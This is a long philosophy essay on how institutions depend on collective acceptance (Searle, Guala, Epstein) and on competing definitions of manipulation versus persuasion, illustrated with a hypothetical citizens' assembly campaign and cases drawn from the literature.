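# Persuasion and Manipulation in Changing Institutions

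## How do institutions depend on what people accept?

An institution is a standing set of roles, rights and duties, such as money, marriage or a court, that exists because people treat it as binding. One of the main claims of social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what such things are, is that institutions depend on the attitudes of the people who live with them. A banknote, for example, stops working as money when nobody will take it in payment. Anyone who wants to found, reform or abolish an institution therefore usually has to change what people accept. This can be done honestly or dishonestly, and philosophers disagree about where the boundary lies. The question has long applied to politicians and campaigners, and it also applies when the persuader is an AI system.

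Influence is any way of changing what someone believes, wants or does. Persuasion is influence by offering reasons that the audience can weigh and reject. Coercion is making someone comply by force, or by a threat so serious that they can't reasonably refuse. Manipulation is influence that works against the target's response to reasons and is neither persuasion nor coercion, though its exact definition is disputed.

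In a hypothetical case, campaigners want their country to accept a new citizens' assembly, in which 150 residents chosen by lot hear evidence and then rule on where new housing should go. The assembly has no police and cannot fine anyone, so its rulings bind only if most people treat them as binding. The campaigners could hold the draw tomorrow, but without that acceptance the residents would only have opinions about housing.

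### Searle's theory of institutional facts

The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known answer in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and revised it in *Making the Social World* (2010). He starts by distinguishing brute facts, which hold independently of human institutions, from institutional facts, which do not. In a published debate with Searle, also titled *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle 2003), the philosopher Barry Smith gives the existence of the planet Earth as an example of a brute fact and the existence of Utah as an example of an institutional one.

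In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle points out that a pocket knife or a pair of shoes does its job because of its physical structure, but nothing in the paper and ink of a twenty-euro note enables it to buy lunch. The note can do that only because people collectively accept that it has a certain standing. Searle uses the term "status function" for a role that a thing or person can perform only because people collectively accept that it has that role. He gives the example of a tribe that builds a wall to keep people out of its territory. Over the years the wall crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step across, yet the tribe and its neighbours go on treating the line as the boundary. The stones now keep people out only because people recognise them as a boundary.

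Searle sums up the pattern as "X counts as Y in context C", where X is the thing or person, Y is the status, and C is the setting in which the status holds. Certain printed pieces of paper (X) count as twenty-euro notes (Y) in the euro area (C). In the invented case, 150 people chosen by lot would have to count as the body that decides about housing in that country. *What Is an Institution?* (Searle, 2007) defines an institution as any collectively accepted system of rules that lets people create facts of this sort. The rules can build on one another. Making certain noises counts as uttering a sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, some promises count as contracts, and one sort of contract counts as getting married. People can also move a status to a new object. A London Review of Books review of the 1995 book *The Construction of Social Reality* gives the example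 of Russians who began to use packets of Marlboro cigarettes in place of rouble notes, which changed what served as money without changing what money was for.

A status matters because of the rights and duties that come with it, which Searle calls deontic powers. The US president may veto legislation and must also give a State of the Union message each year. When people recognise such a power, they have a reason to act that does not depend on what they want. Searle gives the example of a lecture he had promised to give. He might wake up wanting to stay in bed, but the promise still gives him a reason to turn up. For the assembly's ruling to be binding in this sense, a town council that wanted the new houses somewhere else would have to see the ruling as a reason to build them where the assembly said.

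In the 2010 book Searle added the claim that declarations create all institutional facts apart from language itself. Declarations are speech acts that make something so by representing it as so, as when a chairman says "the meeting is adjourned". Similar representations keep an institution going afterwards. Each time someone introduces the president as the president, the office gains a little support, and Searle thinks this is why the Russian revolutionaries cared so much about people addressing one another as "comrade".

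In *Making the Social World*, a review of the later book, Tsohatzidis poses a dilemma here. A declaration is supposed to make something the case just by representing it as the case. If the words take effect only once a whole community accepts them, then the acceptance made it the case, and the words were not a declaration in that sense. Searle's favourite political example rather supports this criticism. No rule in 1776 allowed a group of the king's subjects to create a new country by announcing one. The American founders acted as if there were such a rule, and then had to win recognition for what they had done, partly by fighting. The assembly's campaigners would be in the same position, but without an army. They can proclaim the assembly, but the proclamation will fail if people don't accept it.

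### Can everyone be wrong about an institution?

Smith gives several cases that seem to break the formula "X counts as Y", including money in a bank account. There may be no coins or notes set aside for it, and the entry on the bank's computer only records the money, so there is no X to count as Y. Searle conceded that his book had been mistaken on this point. He denied that it hurt the theory, because a status, once people have created it, can continue without any physical object, as corporations and debts do.

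In Smith's other cases, everyone in a community is deceived. A forger floods Albania with false dollar bills that everyone there takes for real. A murderer buries the owner of a house in the cellar, alters the land register and convinces the whole town that the house is his. Smith says the murderer is not the owner, even though everyone counts him as the owner. Real ownership disputes can be nearly as complicated. After German reunification, the local office on the island of Rügen reported that up to twelve people were claiming the same piece of real estate.

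Searle replied that the formula was only a handy reminder that status depends on attitudes, and that he had never offered a method for settling who owns what. To call the bills counterfeit is to apply a standard for what makes a bill genuine, and that standard exists because people accept it. Acceptance therefore attaches in the first place to criteria, and only through them to particular cases. I.e., a town can be wrong about who owns a house because it accepts rules of ownership that the murderer has broken. This seems right, and it matters for anyone trying to change an institution. Deceiving people about whether the assembly's members were really chosen by lot is one thing. Changing their minds about whether a lottery is a proper way to choose decision-makers is another, and here, on Searle's account, no further institutional fact stands behind the public's criteria to show that they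 are mistaken. (Whether other kinds of fact could do so is a separate matter.)

### Acceptance, approval, belief and compliance

Acceptance here means treating an institution as binding, whether or not one approves of it. In a 1997 reply to critics, quoted in Flynn's *A Realer Institutional Reality* (2012), Searle insisted that people often go along with institutions they disagree with and may even want to destroy. His wording also moved away from suggesting approval. His 1995 book speaks mainly of collective acceptance, his *Social Ontology* (2006) offers "acceptance or recognition or acknowledgement", and by 2010, as Testa notes in *Ontology of the False State*, he was using "recognition" and "acceptance" as synonyms. "Recognition" suggests less approval, since a tenant can recognise a landlord's right to the rent while resenting it. Testa complains, with some justice, that Searle never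 explains what recognition consists in, and in particular whether it is a conscious attitude or a habit in the background.

People probably accept old institutions mostly out of habit. Searle remarks that status functions tend to work best when nobody notices them. A new assembly would lack that advantage because people would notice it constantly.

Accepting an institution is different from believing the claims behind it. In Searle's view, a king whose subjects think God anointed him holds the office for as long as they recognise his authority, even if the belief is false. Flynn cites Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president, on how people under Communism did not have to believe the regime's ideology but had to behave as though they did. Flynn nevertheless argues that Searle gives belief too little weight. Some institutions rest on a claim about the world, such as the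 Pharaoh's descent from the sun god or the "self-evident" truths of the American Declaration of Independence. The claim need not be true, but enough people have to believe it. Once they stop, the institution keeps its outward form but is easy to overthrow. The assembly also rests on such a claim, that residents chosen by lot will judge fairly on behalf of everyone else.

Acceptance is hard to separate from mere compliance, and Leezenberg (2011), in *The Contract of Language*, objects that Searle conflates the two. When an employer says "You're fired", Searle's analysis has both sides agreeing that the job is over, although the employee may only see no way to fight it. Leezenberg also quotes Searle's remark that many Germans under the Nazis went along with the institutional structure, without endorsing it, out of nationalism, indifference, prudence or apathy. Searle counts all of this as acceptance.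 But a person who obeys from prudence alone is acting on a wish to stay safe, which fits badly with Searle's own idea that recognising an institution gives people reasons independent of their wishes. A narrower notion of acceptance, which excludes obedience from prudence alone, seems more useful. Under it, a driver who pays a fine because she owes it accepts the traffic court, even if she resents paying, but she only complies if she hands the same sum to armed men at a roadblock.

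### The objection from dictatorships

If acceptance excludes mere compliance, long-lived dictatorships are a problem for Searle's theory. Searle says that institutional facts last only while enough members of the relevant community continue to recognise them. Han, in *Searle’s Theory of Social Reality and Some Social Reality*, argues that Searle mistakes a description of democracies for a universal truth. Han grants that Nazism and Communism had wide support at first, but thinks that such regimes can continue long after losing it, using the police and the army to create laws and offices. The parades through Red Square displayed an acceptance that the authorities had forced on people, which Searle's theory is not about.

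Searle answered in the 1995 book that guns are useless except to people prepared to use them together, under recognised lines of command, and a chain of command is itself an institution. The man with the gun is often among the least powerful people in such an organisation, and someone at a desk holds the power. In the later lecture, Searle adds that totalitarian leaders look all-powerful from outside but are desperately insecure, and that Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini constantly struggled against the threat of subversion.

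Han accepts the first part of this but denies that it is enough. Recognised authority may explain why the soldiers obey the man at the desk, but not why the population obeys the soldiers, and the relevant community is surely the population, not the ruling party. Han admits that the collapse of the Soviet Union and of Communist Eastern Europe fits Searle's account, but points out that the crackdowns in Prague in 1968 and around Tiananmen Square in 1989 succeeded.

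Han has the stronger argument about the population, but a more modest claim still holds. At least the people who operate an institution have to accept it, and force can then extend its reach to others who merely comply. The less force is available, the more widely the institution has to be accepted. The citizens' assembly has no force, so it needs the general public to accept it.

### Guala's alternative: rules and expectations

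In *Understanding Institutions* (2016), the philosopher Francesco Guala explains institutions as rules in equilibrium rather than by collective acceptance. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody does better by departing from it alone, so each person has reason to follow the rule as long as the others do. A shopkeeper takes a banknote because she expects her suppliers to take it from her, and they take it because they expect the same of their own suppliers. On Guala's account, the fact that a central bank issued the note is only a convenient signal of what she can expect. *Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?* (Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae 2018), a critique of the book, quotes an earlier article in which Guala says that the attitudes that matter are "directed toward the attitudes of other people".

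A pattern like this can develop without any declaration. *Searle on social ontology*, an essay on Searle's later book, uses an example from the philosopher David Lewis. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents developed a practice where the original caller rang back while the other person waited, and they kept to it because each expected the other to. Newcomers could learn it from experience.

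Guala also argues against acceptance theories in general. If something is money because the community believes it is money, then the community cannot be wrong about what money is, and economists have nothing to discover. But economists do make discoveries about money, so Guala concludes that the theory is false. Mäkelä and colleagues give a reply that seems sufficient. They say that people accept something local, for instance that these notes are money here, and can do so while being badly confused about money in general. Searle had already allowed that participants may hold false theories of their own institutions.

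Expectations may not explain everything Guala uses them to explain. Mäkelä and colleagues give the example of a traffic light. A red light cannot physically stop a car, and drivers must take it to mean "stop" before they can form expectations about who will stop, so the equilibrium may depend on a status function after all. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, a reply to Guala and his co-author Frank Hindriks, Searle argues that people can have a reason to keep a promise even when they do not want to and have nothing to gain. He thinks the rival theories do not even address how this is possible.

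Guala and Searle are closer than their dispute suggests, since both hold that an institution consists largely in what people go on doing. They differ over which attitudes sustain it, and that difference matters in practice to anyone hoping to change an institution. Suppose that every town council would follow the assembly's ruling provided it expected at least six in ten of the other councils to follow it. If they all expect three in ten to follow, none will, but if they all expect eight in ten, all will. Their opinion of the assembly is the same in both cases, and only their beliefs about one another differ. A campaign could therefore convince everyone of the assembly's merits and still not get any council to follow the ruling, if it didn't also change what the councils expect one another to do.

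### What would have to change for the assembly

Taking the two accounts together, acceptance of the assembly would require changes in several attitudes:

- People would have to believe certain things about the assembly itself: that it exists, that the draw is honest, that its members hear the evidence before they rule. Acceptance cannot make these beliefs true.
- They would have to adopt a new criterion, on which being chosen by lot gives a group of residents the standing to decide.
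- They would have to treat a ruling as a reason to act, including when it goes against them.
- They would have to expect their neighbours, and other towns, to do the same.
- They would have to expect judges, ministers and local officials to act on the rulings.
- They would have to stop giving the last word on housing to the councils or the parliament that have it now.

People can accept an institution without approving of it. A voter who thinks the assembly is a waste of money still accepts it if she follows its rulings as she would follow an act of parliament she had opposed.

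## If institutions change through acceptance, can changing acceptance be wrong?

A common complaint against political campaigns is that they try to change how people think. If institutions depend on acceptance, the complaint applies to nearly every reform, good or bad. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Institutions exist because people accept them.
2. So every change to an institution alters what people accept.
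3. Some changes to institutions are legitimate.
4. So altering what people accept cannot in itself be what makes a change wrong.

Step 1 is Searle's theory in outline, and Guala's account would support it nearly as well, since expectations about other people are attitudes too. Step 3 is hard to deny. When countries gave women the vote, they changed who counted as a voter, and hardly anyone now thinks this wronged the public. Step 2 is too strong as stated, because an institution can change in several ways while people's attitudes stay the same.

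### Floods, conquest and the passing of generations

Some of these changes are physical. A participant in the discussion at *The 12th biennal collective intentionality conference* (2020) imagined a coffee shop that floods overnight. The water ruins the coffee machines, the refrigerators and the cash registers, so the owner's business is gone before anyone knows about it or treats anyone differently. A social fact has changed without any change of attitude. But the flood did not change the rules, including the town's property law and its idea of what a business is. The owner's shop no longer fits that idea.

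Conquest can also change the rules, since an invading army can abolish a parliament without persuading any citizens. The officials who run the new courts have to accept the new laws, but everyone else may comply without accepting them. Conquest is therefore an exception to step 2 for the general population. This exception does little to help a critic who thinks reformers should leave people's minds alone, because conquest replaces persuasion with force.

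Institutions also change as older people die and younger people replace them. Suppose that 30 per cent of voters over fifty and 70 per cent of younger voters accept the citizens' assembly, and that the two groups are equally large, so half the electorate accepts it. If everyone keeps the same opinion for life and each new cohort thinks as the younger group does, acceptance will reach 70 per cent once the older group has died, without anyone changing their mind. The new cohorts most likely got their attitudes from parents, schools and one another, so the question of whether people were influenced fairly also applies to how children form their attitudes.

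### Epstein on grounds and anchors

Ordinary legislation is a more important exception. Amie Thomasson, in *Social Entities*, points out that people can accept a rule under which new things come into existence whenever certain conditions hold. Americans accept that if Congress passes a bill by a majority and the president signs it, there is a new law. That law can take effect without any change in what the public thinks, and most people may never hear of it.

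Thomasson's *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003) gives a general principle for such cases. Something belongs to an institutional kind K exactly when it meets some set of conditions C that people collectively accept as sufficient for being a K. One can therefore change whether something is a K either by changing the thing, so that it starts or stops meeting C, or by changing which conditions people accept. Only the second has to involve anyone's attitudes. People may not even know that something meets the conditions. If a society accepts that whoever pulls the sword from the stone is king, and a passing foreigner pulls it out unseen, he is the rightful king even though the society doesn't know it.

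The philosopher Brian Epstein calls the two parts grounds and anchors. Grounds are the facts that make a particular thing meet the conditions, and anchors are the facts that set those conditions. *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* applies this to a dollar bill. The ground for the bill being money is that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued it. On Searle's theory, the anchor is people's collective acceptance of the rule that bills issued by the Bureau count as money.

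*Anchoring versus Grounding* (Epstein 2019) uses the case of Ratko Mladic, the Bosnian Serb general accused of war crimes at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. His lawyers might argue that there was no massacre at Srebrenica in 1995, or that he did not order it. Both claims concern the grounds. They might also argue that ordering such a massacre is not a war crime, or that a soldier who follows orders cannot commit one. To answer the second pair of arguments, the judge would have to find out what the conditions for being a war criminal are and what anchors them. Epstein lists customary practice, earlier cases, statutes, treaties, jury decisions and internationally recognised human rights among the anchors.

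Jonathan Schaffer, another philosopher, objects that anchoring is only a kind of grounding, so the treaties and customs are among the grounds for Mladic being a war criminal. Epstein replies that there could be war criminals even in a world with no Geneva Convention or international court, so the anchors can't be among the grounds. Schaffer agrees that there could be, but explains this differently, for instance by how English speakers have defined the words. It makes little difference to a reformer who is right, because on either view one can change what falls under a rule without changing the rule.

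A legislature that passes a housing law changes the grounds and leaves the anchors as they are, because the public already accepts that parliament can make law. But the change may not last unless people also accept the law itself. *What is anchor individualism?* (2016), an essay on Epstein's work, adds that people have to recognise new legislation as legitimate and binding. If parliament set up the citizens' assembly by statute, many people would probably accept it on parliament's authority. If they didn't, the statute would still exist, but the town councils would go on building wherever they liked. The legislature's own powers also depend on acceptance that somebody once had to win.

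### Do all anchors involve acceptance?

Epstein also doubts that anchors always consist in acceptance, and in a reply to critics calls collective acceptance "certainly not adequate" as a general theory of anchoring. This is a deeper challenge to step 2. Philosophers have explained even ownership in different ways. Many communities once held that whoever first occupied a piece of empty land owned it. Hume traced such conventions to shared beliefs about what would benefit everyone, whereas Searle traces them to the collective acceptance of a rule.

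Epstein (2014), in *How Many Kinds of Glue Hold the Social World Together?*, argues that no single account covers the whole social world, and takes three examples from the Venetian printer Aldus Manutius. In the late fifteenth century, Aldus commissioned a slanted typeface called Aldino. A letter is in Aldino only if it descends by copying from the original metal punches, so an identical letter designed independently would not count. Aldus also printed small editions of the classics, but a modern paperback is a pocket book because it is easy to carry in a pocket, whether or not it was copied from his. Any slanted script counts as italic type, whatever its ancestry or use. In each case a history of copying largely fixed the category, and nobody had to accept a rule about it first.

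The examples are convincing for typefaces, but institutions, unlike italic letters, give people rights and duties, and their anchors look more like the ones in the Mladic case. Customs, precedents and treaties mostly consist of people treating something as binding. *What is anchor individualism?* also describes a position on which every form of anchoring, including acts of legislatures, derives from the attitudes, beliefs and actions of individuals and groups. That may be too sweeping, but it seems close to the truth for institutions that give people rights and duties.

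Some social facts exist without anyone noticing them. Thomasson observes that a society can have recessions without having the concept of a recession. A company's pay system can likewise be biased against women without anyone having designed it that way. Each hiring, firing and promotion depends on accepted rules about what counts as one, but the bias is a pattern in the results, and no one has to hold any view about it. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, classifies recession and racism as social kinds that don't depend on anyone's attitudes towards them, unlike money and war. A government can therefore end a recession without changing what anybody thinks about recessions. But a recession is a by-product of institutions such as wages, loans and contracts, not an institution itself, so it falls outside the argument.

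### Why "most change" is enough

Step 2 should be corrected to "Most changes to institutions, and nearly all changes to the rules behind them, alter what people accept." The conclusion still follows, because it needs only one legitimate change that altered acceptance, such as votes for women. If altering acceptance were wrong in itself, that change would have been wrong too.

The exceptions are accidents, force, waiting for a generation to die, and the use of powers that people already accept. A critic can't reasonably tell reformers to keep to these, because a country that did so could never peacefully and deliberately give itself a new kind of authority.

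The critic has two better replies. One is that acceptance can change without anyone trying to change it. Perhaps only those changes are legitimate, and deliberately changing other people's minds is wrong. This is hard to believe, because it would condemn every suffragist who printed a pamphlet or spoke at a meeting.

The other reply is that changing acceptance always does some harm, which a good enough reform can outweigh, just as a patient's recovery justifies the injury of a surgeon's cut. The four steps do not strictly rule this out. But a surgeon who could get the same result without cutting should do so. By the same reasoning, campaigners who could get the assembly running without convincing anyone that it was a good idea should prefer to do that. This seems backwards, because giving people good reasons to accept something does not appear to harm them at all.

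The argument removes only one objection to changing acceptance. Someone who has deceived a whole town, for example, still cannot defend himself by saying that every reform changes minds.

### Reforming an authority or changing the standard

The argument is still uncomfortable, because an agent who wants people to live under an authority they regard as legitimate can achieve this in two ways. Suppose a housing agency has the power to decide where new homes go, but only 30 per cent of residents think it has any right to. Most residents believe a legitimate authority must hear both sides in public, and the agency meets behind closed doors. It could open its meetings, or it could keep them closed and spend its budget on convincing residents that experts do not need to hear anyone. Suppose also that, either way, 80 per cent regard the agency as legitimate a year later.

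Most people would find the second course more troubling, but not because it changed attitudes, since both did. Opening the meetings changed what residents believed about the agency, and the publicity campaign changed what they required of it. In Epstein's terms, the agency altered the grounds of its legitimacy in one case and tried to alter the anchors in the other. (This concerns what residents count as legitimate. Whether the agency really has a right to rule may be a further moral question.)

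Changing people's standards for an authority is not wrong in itself. The suffragists did it when they persuaded people that a parliament elected only by men was not good enough, and the campaigners for the citizens' assembly are trying to do it by changing the standard from election to lottery. An agency can also do wrong without changing the standard. For example, it could hold public hearings on a decision it has already made, with actors playing the residents. Residents would still believe that both sides deserve a hearing, but the agency would have denied them a real one.

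### The beliefs behind acceptance

The staged hearings work by giving people a false belief, which can change what they accept because acceptance so often rests on beliefs. Flynn distinguishes two ways people show that an institution is legitimate, which she calls validation and justification. Validation appeals only to the system's own rules. Barack Obama could command the US Army because he was president, and he was president because of the electoral college's vote and his swearing-in. The Constitution gave those their effect, and it was valid because state conventions had ratified it under a rule in the Constitution itself, so the reasoning is circular. Most people want a better reason than "because we say so", and they turn to religion, a theory of human nature or ethical principles. Flynn calls this justification, whether or not the claims are true.

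Flynn borrows Searle's example of a baseball umpire. When the umpire calls a pitch a strike, it counts as a strike, but umpires are supposed to call strikes only on pitches that meet the definition. Players can argue with a call and keep playing, even if they all think it was wrong. But if they came to believe that the calls were generally untruthful, she thinks the game might collapse or turn into something else.

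People likewise treat a court's judgments as binding partly because they think the judges are impartial, which is an ordinary belief that evidence can support or refute. Suppose the judges are taking bribes. A journalist who exposes them will lower acceptance of the court, and a minister who hides the evidence will preserve it. The minister does wrong, even though only the journalist changes people's attitudes. So someone can wrong the public by preserving its acceptance of an institution as well as by altering it.

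People can also reject claims of this kind. The early Christians in Rome could say that the religious claims behind the state were false, whereas a player who dislikes a rule of baseball can say only that it is unpleasant or works badly. Flynn describes how the Christians refused the ceremonies that implied belief in the Roman gods while accepting much of the government's power. Rulers therefore have a motive to protect the claims from scrutiny. Thomasson notes that important institutions typically acquire justifying stories, some false or mythical, that help make people conform, and that much social criticism consists of showing what an institution is really based on.

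### MacIntyre's charge against emotivism

Evidence cannot settle every claim behind an institution. It could show whether the draw for the assembly was honest, but whether a lottery is a fair way to hand out power is at least partly a question of value. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that modern societies have lost the means to reason about such questions. He was criticising emotivism, the doctrine that moral judgements only express preferences or feelings. The emotivist C. L. Stevenson held that people also use moral language to spread their preferences and feelings to others. *Can non-cognitivists explain the assertoric form of moral judgments?* describes calling something bad, on his view, as booing it and telling the listener to boo as well.

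The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* quotes his charge that emotivism leads to the "obliteration" of any real difference between manipulating people and dealing with them in other ways. If moral talk can only express and shift attitudes, giving an argument and playing on people's fears are the same sort of act, and they can be compared only by how well they work. MacIntyre thought emotivism was false because he believed that people can work out rationally what the best life for human beings is, but he thought that modern people behave as if emotivism were true. In the American dispute over abortion, for example, one side starts from the claim that abortion is murder and the other from privacy or rights. Each side reasons correctly from its premises, but neither can give the other a reason to change them, so both fall back on protest and indignation.

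Because all moral talk alters attitudes, one can conclude that altering attitudes is not what makes manipulation wrong. MacIntyre takes this four-step argument further, concluding that an emotivist cannot identify anything else wrong with it.

This is too quick, because expressivists, who also hold that moral judgements express attitudes rather than state facts, can still distinguish good arguments from bad ones. *The Very Idea Of Ethical Arguments* (2014) works towards an expressivist account of ethical argument in which attitudes, like beliefs, can be consistent or inconsistent and can bear on one another. Suppose that a councillor thinks everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, and knows that new housing affects tenants, but supports keeping tenants out of the assembly. An opponent can point out the conflict, and the councillor can then let the tenants in, give up the principle,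 or explain why tenants are a special case. Another opponent might get the same vote by gathering an angry crowd outside her house, but that would not give her an argument to consider.

*Reasons, inescapability and persuasion* (Sinclair 2016) develops an expressivist theory of statements about moral reasons. The theory is meant to explain how such reasons can be inescapable, meaning that they apply to a person whatever she wants. If it succeeds, an expressivist can say that the councillor has a reason to listen to tenants even if she does not care about them.

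Another, simpler reply is that whether a speaker lied, hid something, or left the listener free to say no is a matter of fact on any theory of moral language. An emotivist can notice these facts and disapprove of some of them. MacIntyre could answer that this disapproval is just one more preference. Perhaps it is, but the factual difference between the two opponents would remain.

His case is stronger when disagreements are fundamental. He compares the philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick, whose theories of justice are each coherent but contradict one another, so we cannot choose between them by testing for consistency. If half the country thinks only elections can confer authority and the other half thinks a lottery can, and both views are coherent, an expressivist may run out of arguments. Campaigners on either side would then be strongly tempted to try something other than argument.

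### Where the fault can lie

If changing attitudes or standards is not wrong in itself, a change might be wrong because of how people bring it about. The assembly's campaigners could frighten people into agreeing or wear them down by repetition, and this could be wrong even if everything they said was true and the assembly turned out well.

Whether changing acceptance is wrong might also depend on how much control people keep over the process. Suppose the campaigners argue honestly but have bought every newspaper in the country, and they write the law so that nobody can abolish the assembly later. They have tricked no one, but people can no longer hear the other side or act on a change of mind. The housing agency's publicity campaign is suspect for a similar reason. Once residents stop expecting open meetings, they lose the standard they could have used to object to closed ones.

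The beliefs that support acceptance might also be false. For example, a software error might leave everyone under thirty out of the draw, while campaigners who don't know about the error argue fairly and leave people every chance to object. Nobody has manipulated anyone, but people accepted the assembly because they thought every resident had an equal chance of a seat. When they learn about the error, they will have good reason to reconsider.

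## What makes an attempt to influence someone manipulative?

Suppose that the campaigners for the citizens' assembly try four tactics:

- They send out a leaflet under the campaign's own name. Everything in it is true, but the writers leave out that a trial assembly in one town cost twice its budget, because they know that this would rightly worry some readers.
- They release a film about families sleeping in cars, which leaves most viewers afraid of losing their own homes. Few viewers are at any real risk, but the film-makers sincerely think that everyone should be this frightened. They tested several versions and kept the one that won the most support.
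- They pay a professor to recommend the assembly on television while claiming to be independent.
- Their supporters ring a neighbour's doorbell every evening until she signs a pledge to back the assembly, just to make them stop.

Nobody uses force or a serious threat, so none of the four cases is coercion, and only the leaflet looks much like persuasion. Whether all four are manipulation depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about.

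*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), separates the question of which kinds of influence are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. An answer to one question can cause problems for an answer to the other. For example, if manipulation included all influence except rational persuasion and coercion, and were always wrong, then even dressing smartly for a job interview would be wrong.

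Most philosophers also avoid making wrongness part of the definition of "manipulation", whereas "murder" means wrongful killing. *Online manipulation*, a survey of the field, reports a reason Allen Wood gave for this (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022). People often say that something is wrong because it is manipulative, which would explain very little if "manipulative" already meant "wrong".

### Bypassing or damaging reason

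The simplest definition of manipulation, as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning altogether, would exclude almost everything people ordinarily call manipulation. Subliminal advertising, as people imagine it, would fit the definition. The neighbour who signs the pledge would not, because she has thought about it and decided that she would rather sign than hear the bell again.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offered a more plausible version in 2019. They wrote that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. The two figures are equivalent,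 and a patient may never notice that the wording affected their choice.

Guilt trips are the usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes Janice, who has booked a trip to Brazil. Her father thinks she should save her money, so he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice feels guilty and cancels. The guilt trip can work even if she knows exactly what he is doing.

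Manipulation does not seem to require secrecy, though secrecy often helps a manipulator. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, notes that Susser and his co-authors classify open influence as either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. This is hard to accept in Janice's case, because her father makes no threat that she could not reasonably refuse and doesn't give her his real reason. Radim Belohrad offers another defence of the secrecy requirement in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, which is that manipulators hide their intentions even when they influence people openly. Janice's father does hide that his real worry is money, but a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone hides nothing.

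In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that manipulators need not damage anyone's reasoning either. In one of his cases, Jacques believes in God, and thinks that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin thinks James manipulated Jacques, even though James used only good arguments and Jacques reasoned properly from his own beliefs.

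If Gorin is right, some persuasion is also manipulation, so the two should not be defined as mutually exclusive. In 2018 Gorin defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. James's influence seems to fit this definition, because he chose his arguments for their effect and would presumably have used bad ones if they had worked better. One could reply that James did wrong by bringing about his cousin's death, but that this wrong was not manipulation. It is also unclear which reasons an influence has to track, since Jacques had a reason to die given his own beliefs, but perhaps not in fact.

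Massimo Renzo's 2025 account adds a condition about the manipulator's purpose. In his view, a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them fall short. People fall short if they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. The paid professor fits this account well. Viewers sensibly give extra weight to an independent expert, and the campaign uses this to mislead them. Even if the assembly is an excellent idea, they will support it partly for a bad reason.

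Renzo also has to say which reasons count. His definition seems to exclude the film-makers, because they think viewers are right to be terrified and so do not intend anyone to fall short. A defender could say that the film-makers made an honest mistake and did not manipulate anyone, but this is less convincing because they chose the film by testing which version won the most support.

### Trickery

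In 1996 Noggle compared manipulation to adjusting levers in someone's mind that control belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should fit what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. A person acts manipulatively when he tries to move someone's levers away from these settings.

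The standard example of manipulation is Iago, who tricks Othello into a false belief about his wife and an undeserved jealous rage at her. Noggle's theory explains why stirring up emotion isn't always manipulative. He imagines someone describing starving children in Rwanda so vividly that the listener feels as sad as their suffering deserves. This brings the listener's emotion closer to the ideal, so Noggle calls it "non-rational counselling" instead.

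In 1995, Claudia Mills defined manipulation more narrowly, as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill's counterexample is a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will make buyers more eager. Mills's definition misses this case because the owner isn't offering the smell as a reason to buy the house. Noggle's definition covers it because the smell is a poor motive for buying a house. By the same definition, a baker who puts a fresh batch in an open window doesn't manipulate anyone, since the smell is a good motive for buying a cookie.

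Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition is nearly right but covers too much. She invents two cases in which George W. Bush is unsure whether to invade Iraq. In one, Dick Cheney flatters Bush's image of himself as a tough cowboy, and Barnhill calls this manipulation. In the other, Karl Rove tells Bush that looking tough will get him re-elected. Rove is also encouraging a bad motive, but Barnhill regards this as ordinary advice. Her 2014 definition therefore adds that the influence must make people fall short in ways that typically go against their self-interest, or probably do so in the circumstances. This distinction seems odd, since Rove exploits a fault in Bush just as Cheney does.

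Trickery theories also seem to miss some cases. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a husband who cooks horribly and tells his wife to eat his food or he will hurt himself. She may be right to believe him and to worry, so he has not tricked her. Klenk also describes a politician who wins office with good arguments for protecting the environment, although she does not care about it. Belohrad's claim that manipulators always deceive people about their intentions would cover the politician, but it fits the husband less well because his intentions are obvious.

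### Whose standard decides what is faulty?

The film leaves most viewers more frightened than they should be, but the film-makers think that much fear is appropriate. Trickery theorists have to decide whose standards count. Noggle argued in 1996 that the influencer's do, which means the film is not manipulative. He thought there may be no objective standard, because reasonable people often disagree about which emotion a situation calls for. He also rejected the target's standards, because influencers often don't know them and so couldn't tell whether they were manipulating anyone. Using the influencer's standards also makes manipulation resemble lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false.

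Noggle accepted the uncomfortable consequence that a racist who stirs up racial fears does not act manipulatively if he sincerely thinks that people ought to have them. Werner offers worse cases. A racist school principal talks down to a student from an oppressed group to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly, because he believes that people like her should be submissive. Another character, Egon, believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. He deceives people and plays on their emotions whenever it suits him, but by his own standards he never leads anyone astray. It seems absurd to conclude that Egon never manipulates anyone.

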